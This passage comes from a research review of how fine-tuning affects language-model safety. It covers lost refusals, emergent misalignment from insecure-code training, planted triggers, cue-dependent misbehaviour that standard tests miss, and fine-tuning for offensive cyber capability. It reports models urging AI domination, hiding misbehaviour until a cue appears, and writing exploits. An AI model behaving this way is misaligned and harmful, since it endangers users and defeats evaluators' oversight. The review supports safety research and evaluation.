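| GLM-4-9B | 63.3% → 72.4% | 13.7% → 1.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.3% → 86.0% | 6.0% → 3.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30.1% → 42.0% | 40.1% → 37.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50.2% → 77.8% | 19.9% → 3.2% |

All five models refused less and carried out more harmful tasks, but the two changes differed in size. Qwen2.5-7B's attack success rose by 28 points while its refusals fell by only 3, so most of the rise must have come from tasks that the model had previously neither refused nor completed. Averaged over the five models, attack success rose by about 20 points and refusals fell by about 9, so fewer refusals can explain at most about half of the rise. The rest looks like added skill. The same training raised Gemini's success on harmless tasks from 51% to 84%, and an agent that writes better code will also carry out harmful instructions more reliably.

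The open models also refused few requests before fine-tuning. Many of the test tasks are operations an administrator might reasonably request, so a low refusal rate on them is less alarming than it would be on requests for malware. The study still shows that fine-tuning on harmless code data can remove most of a model's refusals, as it did in Llama, GLM and Gemini.

### Small losses and null results

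In *Do as I do (Safely)*, Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024) found much less damage after fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on seven ordinary task datasets, including maths problems, multiple-choice questions and sentence completion. They concluded that well-meaning users who fine-tuned on such data were unlikely to end up with a harmful model.

Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2025), in *Accidental Vulnerability*, found that fine-tuning on harmless data barely weakened Llama-3.1-8B's refusals. They attacked each model with three automated methods for finding prompts that bypass refusals. The average attack success rate was 18.8% for the original model, 20.4% after training on general instructions, 20.0% after electrical engineering, and 21.7% after either legal or cybersecurity questions. Two harmful datasets raised it to 42.5% and 61.7%. The reported rates move in steps of 1.25 percentage points, which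 implies about 80 test requests for each method. The largest rise from harmless data under any one method, 5 points, would then be four more successful attacks, too few to show that cybersecurity data is riskier than general instructions.

The National Research Council of Canada ran a broader comparison for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, reported in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on five harmless datasets and tested them with 1,840 harmful requests. Safety generally worsened during the first one or two passes through the data and then recovered. Both 8-billion-parameter models finished about as safe as they began, and only the smallest model was more harmful on average at the end. Qwen-3-4B gave harmful answers to 27% of the requests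 before training on maths and 8% afterwards.

Some of these findings contradict each other even for the same model and data. Llama-2-7B had a 41% attack success rate after He and colleagues trained it on GSM8K problems, but Eiras and colleagues found no problem with the same dataset. Vishnubhotla and colleagues' best-performing version of Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 6.9% of requests after GSM8K training, up from 5.1%. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety with the same model and dataset, though a smaller one than harmful data caused. The studies used different graders, test requests and amounts of training, any of which could account for the differences. Overall, the findings suggest that harmless data can weaken refusals badly but often does so only slightly.

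It's also unclear whether coding data weakens refusals more or less than general instruction data does. Hahm and colleagues didn't train matching copies of their models on general data, and their figures don't separate lost refusals from added skill. The maths results from He and colleagues give some reason for concern, since code is also highly structured, but this is only an analogy. A team can't assume that its data is safe just because it's all code.

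### How far ordinary precautions help

The simplest precaution is to add safety examples, which pair harmful requests with refusals, to the training data. Qi and colleagues tested this when fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on the Alpaca dataset. Fine-tuning raised the model's harmfulness rate from 5.5% to 31.8% without safety examples, to 21.8% with 250 of them, to 19.7% with 500, and to 22.1% with 1,000. Even the best mixture prevented less than half of the increase. The researchers expected some shortfall because OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to make the original model safe, while they used only supervised fine-tuning.

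The choice of safety examples matters as well as their number. Eiras and colleagues rewrote safety examples to match the format of the task data. When they trained on data they had deliberately made harmful, adding these examples kept the attack success rate below 1% on one test, compared with 5% to 84% for other ways of mixing in safety data. For a coding assistant, this would mean writing the refusal examples as coding tasks rather than ordinary chat. *DataRx* (2026) reports that difficult safety examples protected three models better than easy ones.

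Some evidence also comes from code models. *MOCHA* (2025), which introduces a test of malicious coding requests, fine-tuned nine models, seven of them built for programming, on safety examples mixed with 10,000 ordinary coding tasks. The models learned to refuse and kept their coding ability. The aim was to add refusals rather than protect existing ones, but the result suggests that a team can include safety data without losing much coding ability.

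Lowering the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, also helps. Qi and colleagues found that higher rates generally did more damage, and *DataRx* reports the same for three models on most tasks. The higher rate also tended to improve task accuracy, so a team that tunes only for accuracy may pick the setting that weakens safety the most. Mistral, whose refusals were initially the weakest of the three, lost a lot of safety even at the lower rate. *AsFT* (2025) found that two methods based on safety data also depended on the learning rate, performing well only within a narrow range.

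Reinforcement learning might avoid much of the problem. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, studied it on maths and coding tasks, with a penalty for drifting from the original model. In their analysis, training multiplies the probability of each way of answering, r, by a factor that grows with its chance of success:

p_new(r) ∝ p_old(r) · exp(g(r)/β)

Here g(r) is the chance that r earns the reward, and β is the strength of the penalty. If success and safety are statistically independent, favouring successful answers leaves the share of safe ones unchanged. If no answer to a harmful request can earn the reward, every answer gets the same factor, so their probabilities don't change.

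This argument treats each request separately, but a real model uses the same weights for all of them, so training on code can still change its answers to harmful requests. The experimental evidence matters more. Cho and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models on five collections totalling 1,418 harmful prompts and report that this kind of training maintained or improved safety. Only one of the trained models had learned from coding tasks, and the supervised models in the comparison had trained on maths, so the evidence is weaker for code than for maths. The finding is consistent with Fraser and colleagues' experiment, since reinforcement learning also trains a model on answers it wrote itself.

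### Testing again after fine-tuning

Even with these precautions, a developer cannot assume that the safety results published for the original model still hold after fine-tuning. The developer needs to run the same tests before and after fine-tuning, and to repeat them whenever the data or training settings change. Even the random seed, which controls details such as the order of the examples, can affect the results. Fraser and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B on Dolly five times, changing only the seed, and after four passes through the data the share of harmful requests it fulfilled ranged from 73% to 82%. Because one training run is an imperfect guide to the next, the developer needs to test the version that will go to users.

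A single set of test requests isn't enough either, as *SafeTune* (2026) also argues. After maths training, Vishnubhotla and colleagues' Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than the original on one collection of harmful requests and less safe on another. Evaluators also need to read a sample of the answers. When the same researchers trained Qwen-3-4B on multiple-choice questions, its measured harmfulness rose from 27% to 49%, but the model had largely begun replying to harmful requests with single letters, many of which the grader marked as unsafe. Tests of a coding agent should include tasks it can carry out with its tools, because a chat test can't show whether it will delete files.

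Qi and colleagues proposed that licences for open models require this kind of audit, although publishers would have to rely on downstream developers to comply. An audit also can't rule out sabotage. Qi and colleagues built a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo with a hidden trigger. It gave harmful answers to 4.2% of the test requests without the trigger and 63.3% with it. A team that starts from a third party's modified model rather than the original developer's release also takes on this risk.

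## Insecure code and misbehaviour outside coding

Fine-tuning can also make a model misbehave when nobody has asked for anything harmful. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes the insecure-code experiment that led to the term "emergent misalignment". The experiment first appeared in a February 2025 preprint, and *Nature* published an extended study in January 2026.

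The researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The requests did not ask for flawed code, and the answers contained only code, with no comment or warning. GPT-4o rarely wrote insecure code before this training, but afterwards it did so more than 80% of the time on new tasks.

The researchers then asked the model eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, or what a bored person might try. Some answers said that AI should enslave humans, and others gave violent or dangerous advice. GPT-4o gave each answer two scores from 0 to 100, one for how well it fitted human values and one for coherence. According to the article's supplementary information, the researchers discarded answers that scored below 50 for coherence, then counted each remaining answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 for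 values.

The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and the original never did. GPT-4.1, a later hosted model, reached about 50%. The study's open-weight code model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, stayed below about 8% throughout training.

### What the comparison models rule out

Betley and colleagues trained three other kinds of model for comparison, and none of them misbehaved in the same way on the standard questions.

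One kind of comparison model was fine-tuned on secure answers to the same requests. It behaved well, which rules out fine-tuning in general, or training only on code, as the cause of the misbehaviour. In Qwen2.5-Coder, the secure and insecure versions changed similarly for about 40 training updates, then diverged. The probability of misaligned answers kept rising in the insecure version, while the secure version levelled off or improved.

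Another kind of model learned from the same flawed code, but in its dataset the users asked for the flaws, for example to teach a class. These models didn't show the effect even though the answers were identical, so the flaws and vocabulary of the code can't be enough to cause it. Betley and colleagues concluded that the apparent intent behind an answer matters. Adding a flaw without the user's knowledge looks malicious in a way that supplying one on request does not.

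The last comparison distinguishes emergent misalignment from lost refusals. The researchers trained some models to comply with harmful requests, which they did, but these models showed no comparable misbehaviour elsewhere. The insecure-code models typically still refused openly harmful requests, yet gave harmful answers to innocent questions.

In the peer review file for *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, a *Nature* referee argued that Arditi and colleagues' single refusal direction made the result unsurprising, because narrow training could weaken refusal everywhere. Betley and colleagues replied that refusals concern harmful requests, whereas their questions were harmless. The reply is convincing, since a loss of refusals would not explain why a model gives dangerous advice to a bored user. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) also supports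 the reply. It reports that training Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice produced emergent misalignment but had no strong effect on a standard test of harmful requests.

Safety training isn't the cause either. Betley and colleagues got the effect in the base version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which had received no post-training. That model answered every question with code, so they had to put the questions in a programming template, and some answers were hard to classify as either insecure code or broader misbehaviour. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) provide cleaner evidence in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse, and training on bad advice made it about as misaligned as the same training made the ordinary version.

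### Misbehaviour that needs a cue

Like Qi and colleagues, Betley and colleagues planted a trigger, so that some of their models misbehaved only when it appeared in the user's message. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that similar cues can arise without anyone planning them.

They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, then asked the models the usual eight questions. They repeated the questions with an instruction to format the answer like the code in the training data. The table gives the share of misaligned answers.

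| Model | No cue, up to 90% insecure code | With cue, 20% insecure code | With cue, 90% insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% | 43.3% |

Even 5% insecure code was enough to cause some misbehaviour when the cue was present. The same pattern appeared in DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model.

A topic can also be the cue for misaligned answers. In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a question about boredom mentioned a fishing trip.

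*Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* reports that cues can confine a model's misbehaviour even when the training data contains no good examples. Its experiments trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models only on harmful examples, all of which carried a cue. The finding challenges one explanation of confinement in models trained on a mixture, which is that the good examples teach the model where to stop misbehaving.

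Dubiński and colleagues also tested models trained on insecure code that had been requested for teaching. GPT-4.1 still behaved well on the standard questions, but gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the questions came with a similar teaching context. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero in that context. GPT-4o reached only 0.3%, so the finding depends on the model. It still weakens the explanation based on intent, because if an innocent reason had fully accounted for the flawed code, GPT-4.1 should have had nothing malicious to learn from it. One of *Nature*'s referees had suggested that the teaching requests might act as strong contextual cues, and the GPT-4.1 result fits that suggestion.

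A clean result covers only the kinds of prompt that the test included. This is a particular problem for code models because they normally work with code-like formatting. A test made up of plain chat questions may therefore check a coding agent in the setting where the misbehaviour is least likely to appear. Someone assessing a third party's modified model usually can't see its training data either, so they have to guess what cue might trigger the misbehaviour.

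### The "bad character" explanation

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause in GPT-4o's internal activity. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks this activity down into many features. Each is active only some of the time and often corresponds to a recognisable theme. Out of 2.1 million features, they selected about 1,000 whose activity had risen after training on bad advice. They then tested these by steering, that is, adding a feature's pattern to the model's activity or subtracting it.

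The feature with the strongest effect responded to quotations from morally dubious characters, and Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona". Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models reduced their misbehaviour. The researchers limited the steering strength so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent. Several other influential features related to sarcasm.

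One proposed explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character in pre-training, including bad ones. Fine-tuning on flawed code strengthens the tendency to imitate a bad character, because imitating one makes flawed code more likely and so lowers the training loss. The model then shows that character's other habits too, including outside coding.

A simple calculation illustrates the idea. Suppose a model behaves like a helpful programmer with probability 0.99 and like a malicious one with probability 0.01. When nobody has asked for a flaw, the helpful programmer writes one 1% of the time and the malicious programmer 50% of the time. Each flawed answer then multiplies the odds of the malicious character by 50:

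1 : 99 → 50 : 99 → 2,500 : 99

Its probability rises from 1% to 34% after one example and to 96% after two. If the user had asked for the flaw, both characters would be about equally likely to supply it, so its probability would barely change. This matches how the models trained on requested flaws behaved on the standard questions. The numbers are invented, though, and fine-tuning does not update a model this neatly. Even GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers only about half the time.

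Reinforcement learning provides further support. Wang and colleagues rewarded a version of the reasoning model o3-mini for writing insecure code, and its written reasoning sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona". The model had no example answers to copy the character from, so it is more likely that training strengthened a character already present in the model.

Research from 2026 extends this account to open-weight models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) studied four of them. Steering single features made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and brought misaligned models nearly back to their original rates of misaligned answers. The researchers searched a million web documents for the source of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment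 Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified a persona pattern in a model before any harmful fine-tuning, so such patterns are less likely to be merely a by-product of that training.

### Why a model might learn the broad lesson

The persona account does not explain why a model learns to misbehave broadly, when it could also fit the training data by writing flawed code and behaving normally everywhere else. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises work by Soligo and colleagues, who argue that the broad solution is more stable than the narrow one and reaches a lower loss. Training would therefore tend to find the broad solution first.

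Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, searched for a narrow solution by varying how the learning rate changed during training. They found no strong case in which a model fit the training data equally well but behaved better on unrelated questions. This agrees with Soligo and colleagues, although a failed search can't prove that no narrow solution exists. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B on the insecure code and found that how broadly the model misbehaved depended on whether the training used low-rank adaptation or changed all the weights.

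Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the misbehaviour spreads to prompts that the model already represents as similar to the training data, and they reject the persona account. They measured how far 822 test prompts lay from the training data in the original model's internal activity, then fine-tuned the model and scored its answers. The model misbehaved less on prompts that were farther from the training data. The rank correlation averaged −0.73 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship) over 12 combinations of model and dataset, some of them with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the best-performing layer, so the link for any single prompt is probably weaker.

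Li and colleagues also doubt that all emergent misalignment corresponds to a single internal direction. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions produced by bad medical and bad financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, on a scale from −1 to 1, while the directions produced by bad medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice made its behaviour worse. Wang and colleagues had already noticed that insecure code produced an unusual mixture of misbehaviour, with more talk of seeking control and fewer wrong answers than bad advice produced.

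These results fit better with several harmful personas, each more active in some contexts than in others, and count against a single persona that takes over the whole model. The steering experiments remain the best evidence that persona features help to cause the misbehaviour, while Li and colleagues' distances are better predictors of where it will appear. Cue-dependent misbehaviour fits this mixed account.

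### How well the effect holds up in open models

One objection to the original evidence in the review file was that every model except GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 3% of the time or less on a further set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. Betley and colleagues replied with higher figures for GPT-4.1, and argued that a model that tells users to kill themselves is a serious problem even if it does so only a few percent of the time.

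They also pointed to stronger results in open models. Turner and colleagues had found emergent misalignment in Qwen, Gemma and Llama models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, at rates of up to 40%. Chua and colleagues had measured a rate of 18% in Qwen3-32B after training on bad medical advice and 14% after training on bad security advice. These replications show that the effect isn't limited to OpenAI's models, but their training data was bad advice in prose, so they provide little evidence of how strongly insecure code affects an open-weight code model.

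The format of the training data may explain much of that difference. Li and colleagues rewrote the same training content as either advice or code, and the code versions produced about half as much misbehaviour as the advice versions.

The largest comparison so far supports the objection in one respect. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets. Averaged over the eight models, insecure code scored 0.00 on the original eight questions. The researchers also measured eight kinds of misbehaviour separately, using 3,202 test items and leaving out any that overlapped with the subject of the training data. They expressed each change as a share of the room left for the model to get worse:

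Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A rise from 50% to 60%, for example, gives a Δ of 0.2. Insecure code produced a Δ of 0.18 for discrimination, which the eight questions had missed.

The models differed widely, with Δ averaging 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B across all datasets and behaviours. The Qwen result may reflect the training method more than the model's resilience, because low-rank adaptation was applied to only part of its unusual architecture. Refusal rates moved by at most about 6 percentage points in any model, which is further evidence that this misbehaviour is a different problem from lost refusals. Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once on each dataset, and none of the eight models was built specifically for programming.

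Another objection is that damaged models may produce nonsense, or code that a grader mistakes for malice. Betley and colleagues filtered out incoherent answers, and their grader had a separate label for code unrelated to the question. For the base model, which often included insecure code in otherwise harmless answers, they raised the coherence threshold from 50 to 95 and read the remaining answers themselves. Filtering answers the simplest version of the objection but creates a smaller problem, because when coherence falls, a test that scores only coherent answers rests on a smaller and possibly unrepresentative sample. Domingues and colleagues found that coherence fell in all eight models, by 26.5 percentage points in Qwen3-8B. Ministral-3-14B also lost 6.7 points on tests of ability, so some of its apparent misbehaviour may be incompetence.

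The rates also depend heavily on how the questions are worded. When Betley and colleagues asked for answers in a Python template, misbehaviour rose in every insecure-code model, including some that had seemed unaffected. A model's misalignment rate therefore means little without the questions used to measure it. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, and models trained on secure code gave very few, so the effect isn't just an artefact of the wording.

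### Reversing the effect

Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and reversed most of its misbehaviour by training it further on fewer than 200 good examples. With secure code as the examples, only 0.1% of the model's answers were misaligned after 35 updates. Correct health advice worked almost as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned, even though it had nothing to do with programming.

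Recovery was less complete on a wider range of tests, where some behaviours hadn't fully returned to normal after 180 updates. The model trained on health advice also remained more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code. A team could therefore fix how a coding assistant behaves in conversation without stopping it from writing vulnerable software.

Rao and colleagues found that surface features of the data can make a reversal look stronger than it is. Their misaligned Qwen2.5-14B seemed to recover after about 40 examples of good financial advice, and then to resist further training on bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and bad advice could misalign the model again. They tested only one model, on prose advice, so their result doesn't directly overturn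 the one for GPT-4o.

Later training on good data can also hide misbehaviour without removing it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful conversation, far more than Wang and colleagues had needed. The model then gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. With the code-like formatting cue, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without the cue. Most of these misaligned answers came from two of the eight questions.

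## Whether fine-tuning adds offensive skill

Fine-tuning can also be used to make a model better at breaking into computers, and published results vary widely. OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss as good at attacks as it could, but the model barely improved. A year later, Z.ai more than doubled its model's score on a test of writing exploits by changing only the later stages of training.

### Revealed skill and taught skill

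A model can fail a security exercise because it refuses, because it has learned the technique but uses its tools badly or stops too soon, or because it cannot produce a workable approach. Fine-tuning adds offensive skill only when it fixes the third problem, since fixing either of the first two reveals skill the model already had.

Whether fine-tuning brings out hidden skill or adds new skill matters to a developer deciding whether to publish weights. Hidden skill is released with the weights, and anyone who downloads the model may need only a cheap training run or a better prompt to bring it out. To add new skill, someone has to supply practice problems, a way to grade them and enough computing power.

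An experiment can separate added skill from greater compliance fairly well. Evaluators make one version of the model with only its refusals removed and another that is also trained on security problems. They test both versions and the original on problems that were not in any of the models' training data. If the version without refusals beats the original, greater compliance explains the difference. To measure what the security training added, evaluators give both altered versions many tries at each problem. If the security-trained version solves a problem nearly every time and the other solves it once in 50 tries, the training made an existing ability reliable. If the other version still fails after hundreds of tries with good prompts and tools, the training probably added a new ability.

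The experiment can give only a probable answer, because a model that samples its output has some minute chance of producing almost any text, including a working exploit. Saying that a model "has" a skill therefore means that it succeeds within some number of tries, which the evaluators have to choose.

The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds. If every try has the same chance p and the tries are independent, then

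pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Evaluators don't know p, so they run the model n times on a problem, count the c successes and estimate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k runs out of n. The fraction is the share of those picks that contain only failures. With 3 successes in 12 runs, pass@1 is 25% and pass@5 is 84%. The score for a whole test is the average over its problems.

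Evaluators can compare a model's pass@k, the share of tasks it solves at least once in k attempts, before and after training. If the trained model leads at small k but the original catches up as k grows, training mostly brought out skill the model already had, while a lead that remains at large k suggests that training added new skill.

### OpenAI's attempt on gpt-oss

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, which OpenAI published with gpt-oss in August 2025, criticizes the way developers of earlier open models estimated possible harm. They measured how often the released model refused unsafe requests, although a determined attacker would alter the model first. OpenAI instead altered its own model as an attacker would, and called this malicious fine-tuning (MFT).

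OpenAI imagined an adversary with technical expertise, strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning (RL), the ability to collect specialised training data, and a seven-figure computing budget in US dollars. Such a group couldn't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could add a great deal of training to it. OpenAI simulated this adversary by training a nearly final version of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models, with the RL software it uses for its own reasoning models.

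OpenAI trained one version of the model only to stop refusing. That version's refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general ability. OpenAI trained another version on 264 capture-the-flag challenges from high-school and university competitions and an uncategorised set, with access to a command line, security tools and a web browser. It blocked websites that contained solutions, kept the professional-level challenges for the final test, and used Cybench, a separate public collection, to decide when to stop training.

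The researchers also used five cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to chain several steps. They rated four as easy and one as medium. The medium range required the agent to move between several machines and exploit several vulnerabilities in an online shop. The researchers had no human scores for comparison but expected that a security professional could solve all five ranges and most of the challenges.

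On the professional challenges, the security-trained version scored slightly higher than the original, but the gain was within the confidence intervals. No version of gpt-oss outscored o3, a closed OpenAI model, on any of the security tests. No model, including o3, solved any range without hints. OpenAI also tried supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on successful solutions from a stronger internal model, and separately had gpt-oss propose several next steps and pick the best. Neither method added more than four percentage points.

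Removing refusals didn't improve the results because the original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks. Browsing barely helped. The trained model didn't try the browser in 74% of attempts, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%. The model failed mostly because it misjudged how long commands would take, mishandled its tools, used hints poorly and dropped promising approaches too early, problems that have little to do with security knowledge. OpenAI wasn't surprised that more practice on security puzzles didn't fix these problems, because the model had already been trained extensively to work as an agent. In biology, by contrast, malicious fine-tuning (MFT) raised several scores substantially, partly because the model stopped refusing and partly because it became more capable.

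OpenAI gives several reasons its result might understate the danger. The training set was small, and although it was strong on cryptography puzzles, it contained no previously unknown flaws in real software. The tools around the model were simple. Some confidence intervals were also several points wide, so a modest gain could have gone undetected.

The tests could also miss some improvements. When every model scores zero on the ranges, a version that got further into a network before failing looks no better than one that never got started. The challenge scores are pass@12, which hides gains in reliability. If training doubled the model's chance on some challenge from 30% to 60% per try, pass@12 would rise only from 98.6% to almost 100%. The study is therefore better evidence that MFT added few new skills to gpt-oss than that it failed to bring out skills the model already had.

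OpenAI thanks outside groups, including the AI evaluation organisation METR, for their feedback. The August 2025 paper says the results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. The abstract for the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026 says instead that the results led the researchers to believe "the net new harm from releasing gpt-oss is limited". This conclusion concerns one model, compared with others available in the summer of 2025.

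### Why 75% would take 367 tries

An attacker could also skip fine-tuning and run the original model repeatedly. OpenAI fitted a curve to gpt-oss's scores and estimated that the model would need 367 tries per challenge to reach 75% on the professional set.

The simple formula makes this number look absurdly high. With a fixed 20% chance per try, the number of tries needed for 75% is

k = ln(0.25) / ln(0.80) ≈ 6.2

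OpenAI's curve has an extra constant, α, which discounts later tries:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

This is the ordinary formula when α is 1. If p is 0.2 and α is 0.31, 367 tries are equivalent to only about six independent ones.

OpenAI attributes the discount to correlated retries, where a model that has failed once is likely to fail again. Differences in difficulty between challenges can produce this pattern even if the tries at each challenge are independent. Suppose the model has a 39% chance per try on half of the challenges and a 1% chance on the rest. Its average on the first try is still 20%. After six tries it has solved nearly all of the easier half and hardly any of the harder half, so its score is 50%, compared with 74% if all the challenges were equally hard. Reaching 75% takes 69 tries, and would take hundreds if the hardest challenges were harder still.

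The curve doesn't separate how much of the discount comes from difficulty and how much from a model repeating its mistakes. The curve is also an extrapolation, and OpenAI itself calls the estimate naive. Still, the practical point holds over a wide range of values. OpenAI suggests that hundreds of tries may be feasible for a well-resourced attacker who can work in private, for example by searching open-source code for flaws. On a live system, where each failure may alert the defenders, needing so many tries would discourage attackers who want to stay hidden.

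### A 40% gain for less than $36

*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reported a much larger improvement at a much lower cost. The researchers used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the same open-weight code model as in the insecure-code experiments. The budget was eight hours on a single H100, a processor used for AI, which cost under $36. The researchers tested agents on 36 capture-the-flag challenges from a competition for high-school students. The unmodified agent solved 58% of them on the first try, and the best result within the budget was more than 40% higher in relative terms, or at least 81%.

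This result does not measure the effect of fine-tuning. Wei and colleagues tried five ways of improving the agent, only one of which changed the model's weights, and the largest gain came from a method that left the weights alone. The comparison is also between a single try by the original agent and a result that allowed repeated tries. If all 36 challenges were equally hard, a second try alone would lift a 58% score to 82%.

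The fine-tuning results are more useful for telling whether training revealed existing skill or taught new skill. Wei and colleagues used no solutions from people or stronger models, so any gains came from the model's own practice. One fine-tuned version did better than the original on the test challenges at every number of tries they measured. Another version, trained for longer, did better than the original on the practice challenges when each had one try, but worse when each had many, because its attempts had become too similar.

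The longer-trained version fits the pattern of revealed skill. It became more reliable at what it could already do and lost some of the variety that helps with harder problems. The other version's lead does not establish new skill, because Wei and colleagues ran each challenge only 12 times and the original could have caught up with more runs. With only 36 challenges, each is worth almost three percentage points, so small differences between the curves mean little.

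The strongest point Wei and colleagues make is that an attacker's reason to fine-tune a model depends on how many attempts they get. Someone analysing a copy of a program can start again after every failure, so pass@k describes their chance of success. Someone attacking a login page that locks accounts after a few wrong guesses may have only the first attempt, and so has more reason to train the model beforehand. When a model is being evaluated for release, Wei and colleagues recommend increasing the number and length of attempts until the score stops improving, and showing that it has stopped.

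### What more post-training did for GLM-5.3

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026, two months after GLM-5.2. The company says in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that the two share a base model and that "every gain comes from post-training". Comparing them is therefore an unusually good natural experiment, because knowledge from pre-training can't explain their differences.

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai let the model practise security tasks in controlled environments during the added training, to make it better at finding vulnerabilities. Its score on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, rose from 77.2% to 84.5%, and it improved far more at exploiting them. Z.ai writes that the model's ability to exploit flaws grew faster than expected, and the company held back the weights for two weeks of safety work. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026)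 also found, in Anthropic's analysis *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that the model could build complete exploits on its own.

The clearest figures come from ExploitBench, which tests models on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model writes an exploit, and the test software runs it to see which of 16 capabilities it achieves, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker chooses. The score is the share of those capabilities the model achieves.

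CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). It reportedly gave the newer GLM-5.3 about 9.8 points out of 16, or 61%. The second score is nearly three times the first, but CAISI doesn't seem to have calculated the two in the same way.

The GLM-5.3 figure counts the best of three tries at each task, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), a Japanese news report. CAISI doesn't state the number of tries for GLM-5.2, but its margin of error offers a clue. For a share p of n results, the standard error is

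√(p(1 − p) / n)

With one result per capability per task, 16 capabilities and 41 tasks give 656 results and a standard error of 1.6 points. Counting each of three tries separately gives 1,968 results and a standard error of 0.9 points, which is the figure CAISI reports. The same calculation reproduces CAISI's margins for the three other models it ran on the test. CAISI therefore seems to have averaged three tries for GLM-5.2 and taken the best of three for GLM-5.3, which would exaggerate the gain.

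Better evidence comes from Japan's AI Safety Institute, which tested both models under the same conditions with one try per task. The table shows its results alongside the others.

| Tester | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Same scoring for both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's AI Safety Institute | 21.0% | 52.1% | Yes, one try per task |
| Z.ai | 24.4% | 54.4% | Not stated; GLM-5.3's score combines three runs |
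| CAISI | 21.4% | about 61% | Probably not |

Even in the most careful comparison, the score rises about 2.5-fold. The test set-ups also seem to give generally similar scores, since CAISI scored another open model, Kimi K3, at 32% and Z.ai scored it at 32.2%.

The Japanese institute found an even sharper difference at the top of the scale, where an exploit either takes control of the program's execution or runs code the attacker chose. GLM-5.3 reached that level on 8 of the 41 tasks, and GLM-5.2 reached it on none.

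These results came from the institute's second attempt. In the first, GLM-5.3 scored 3.8%, below the 17.5% of its predecessor, GLM-5.2. 日本時事新聞 reports that on 32 of the 41 tasks, GLM-5.3 never called the tool that submits an exploit for grading. The institute then changed three settings for how its software handled the model's reasoning. With the same weights, GLM-5.3's score rose to 52.1%, while GLM-5.2's rose only to 21.0%. An evaluator who had stopped after the first attempt would have concluded that the extra post-training made the model a worse attacker.

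### Did GLM-5.3 learn something new?

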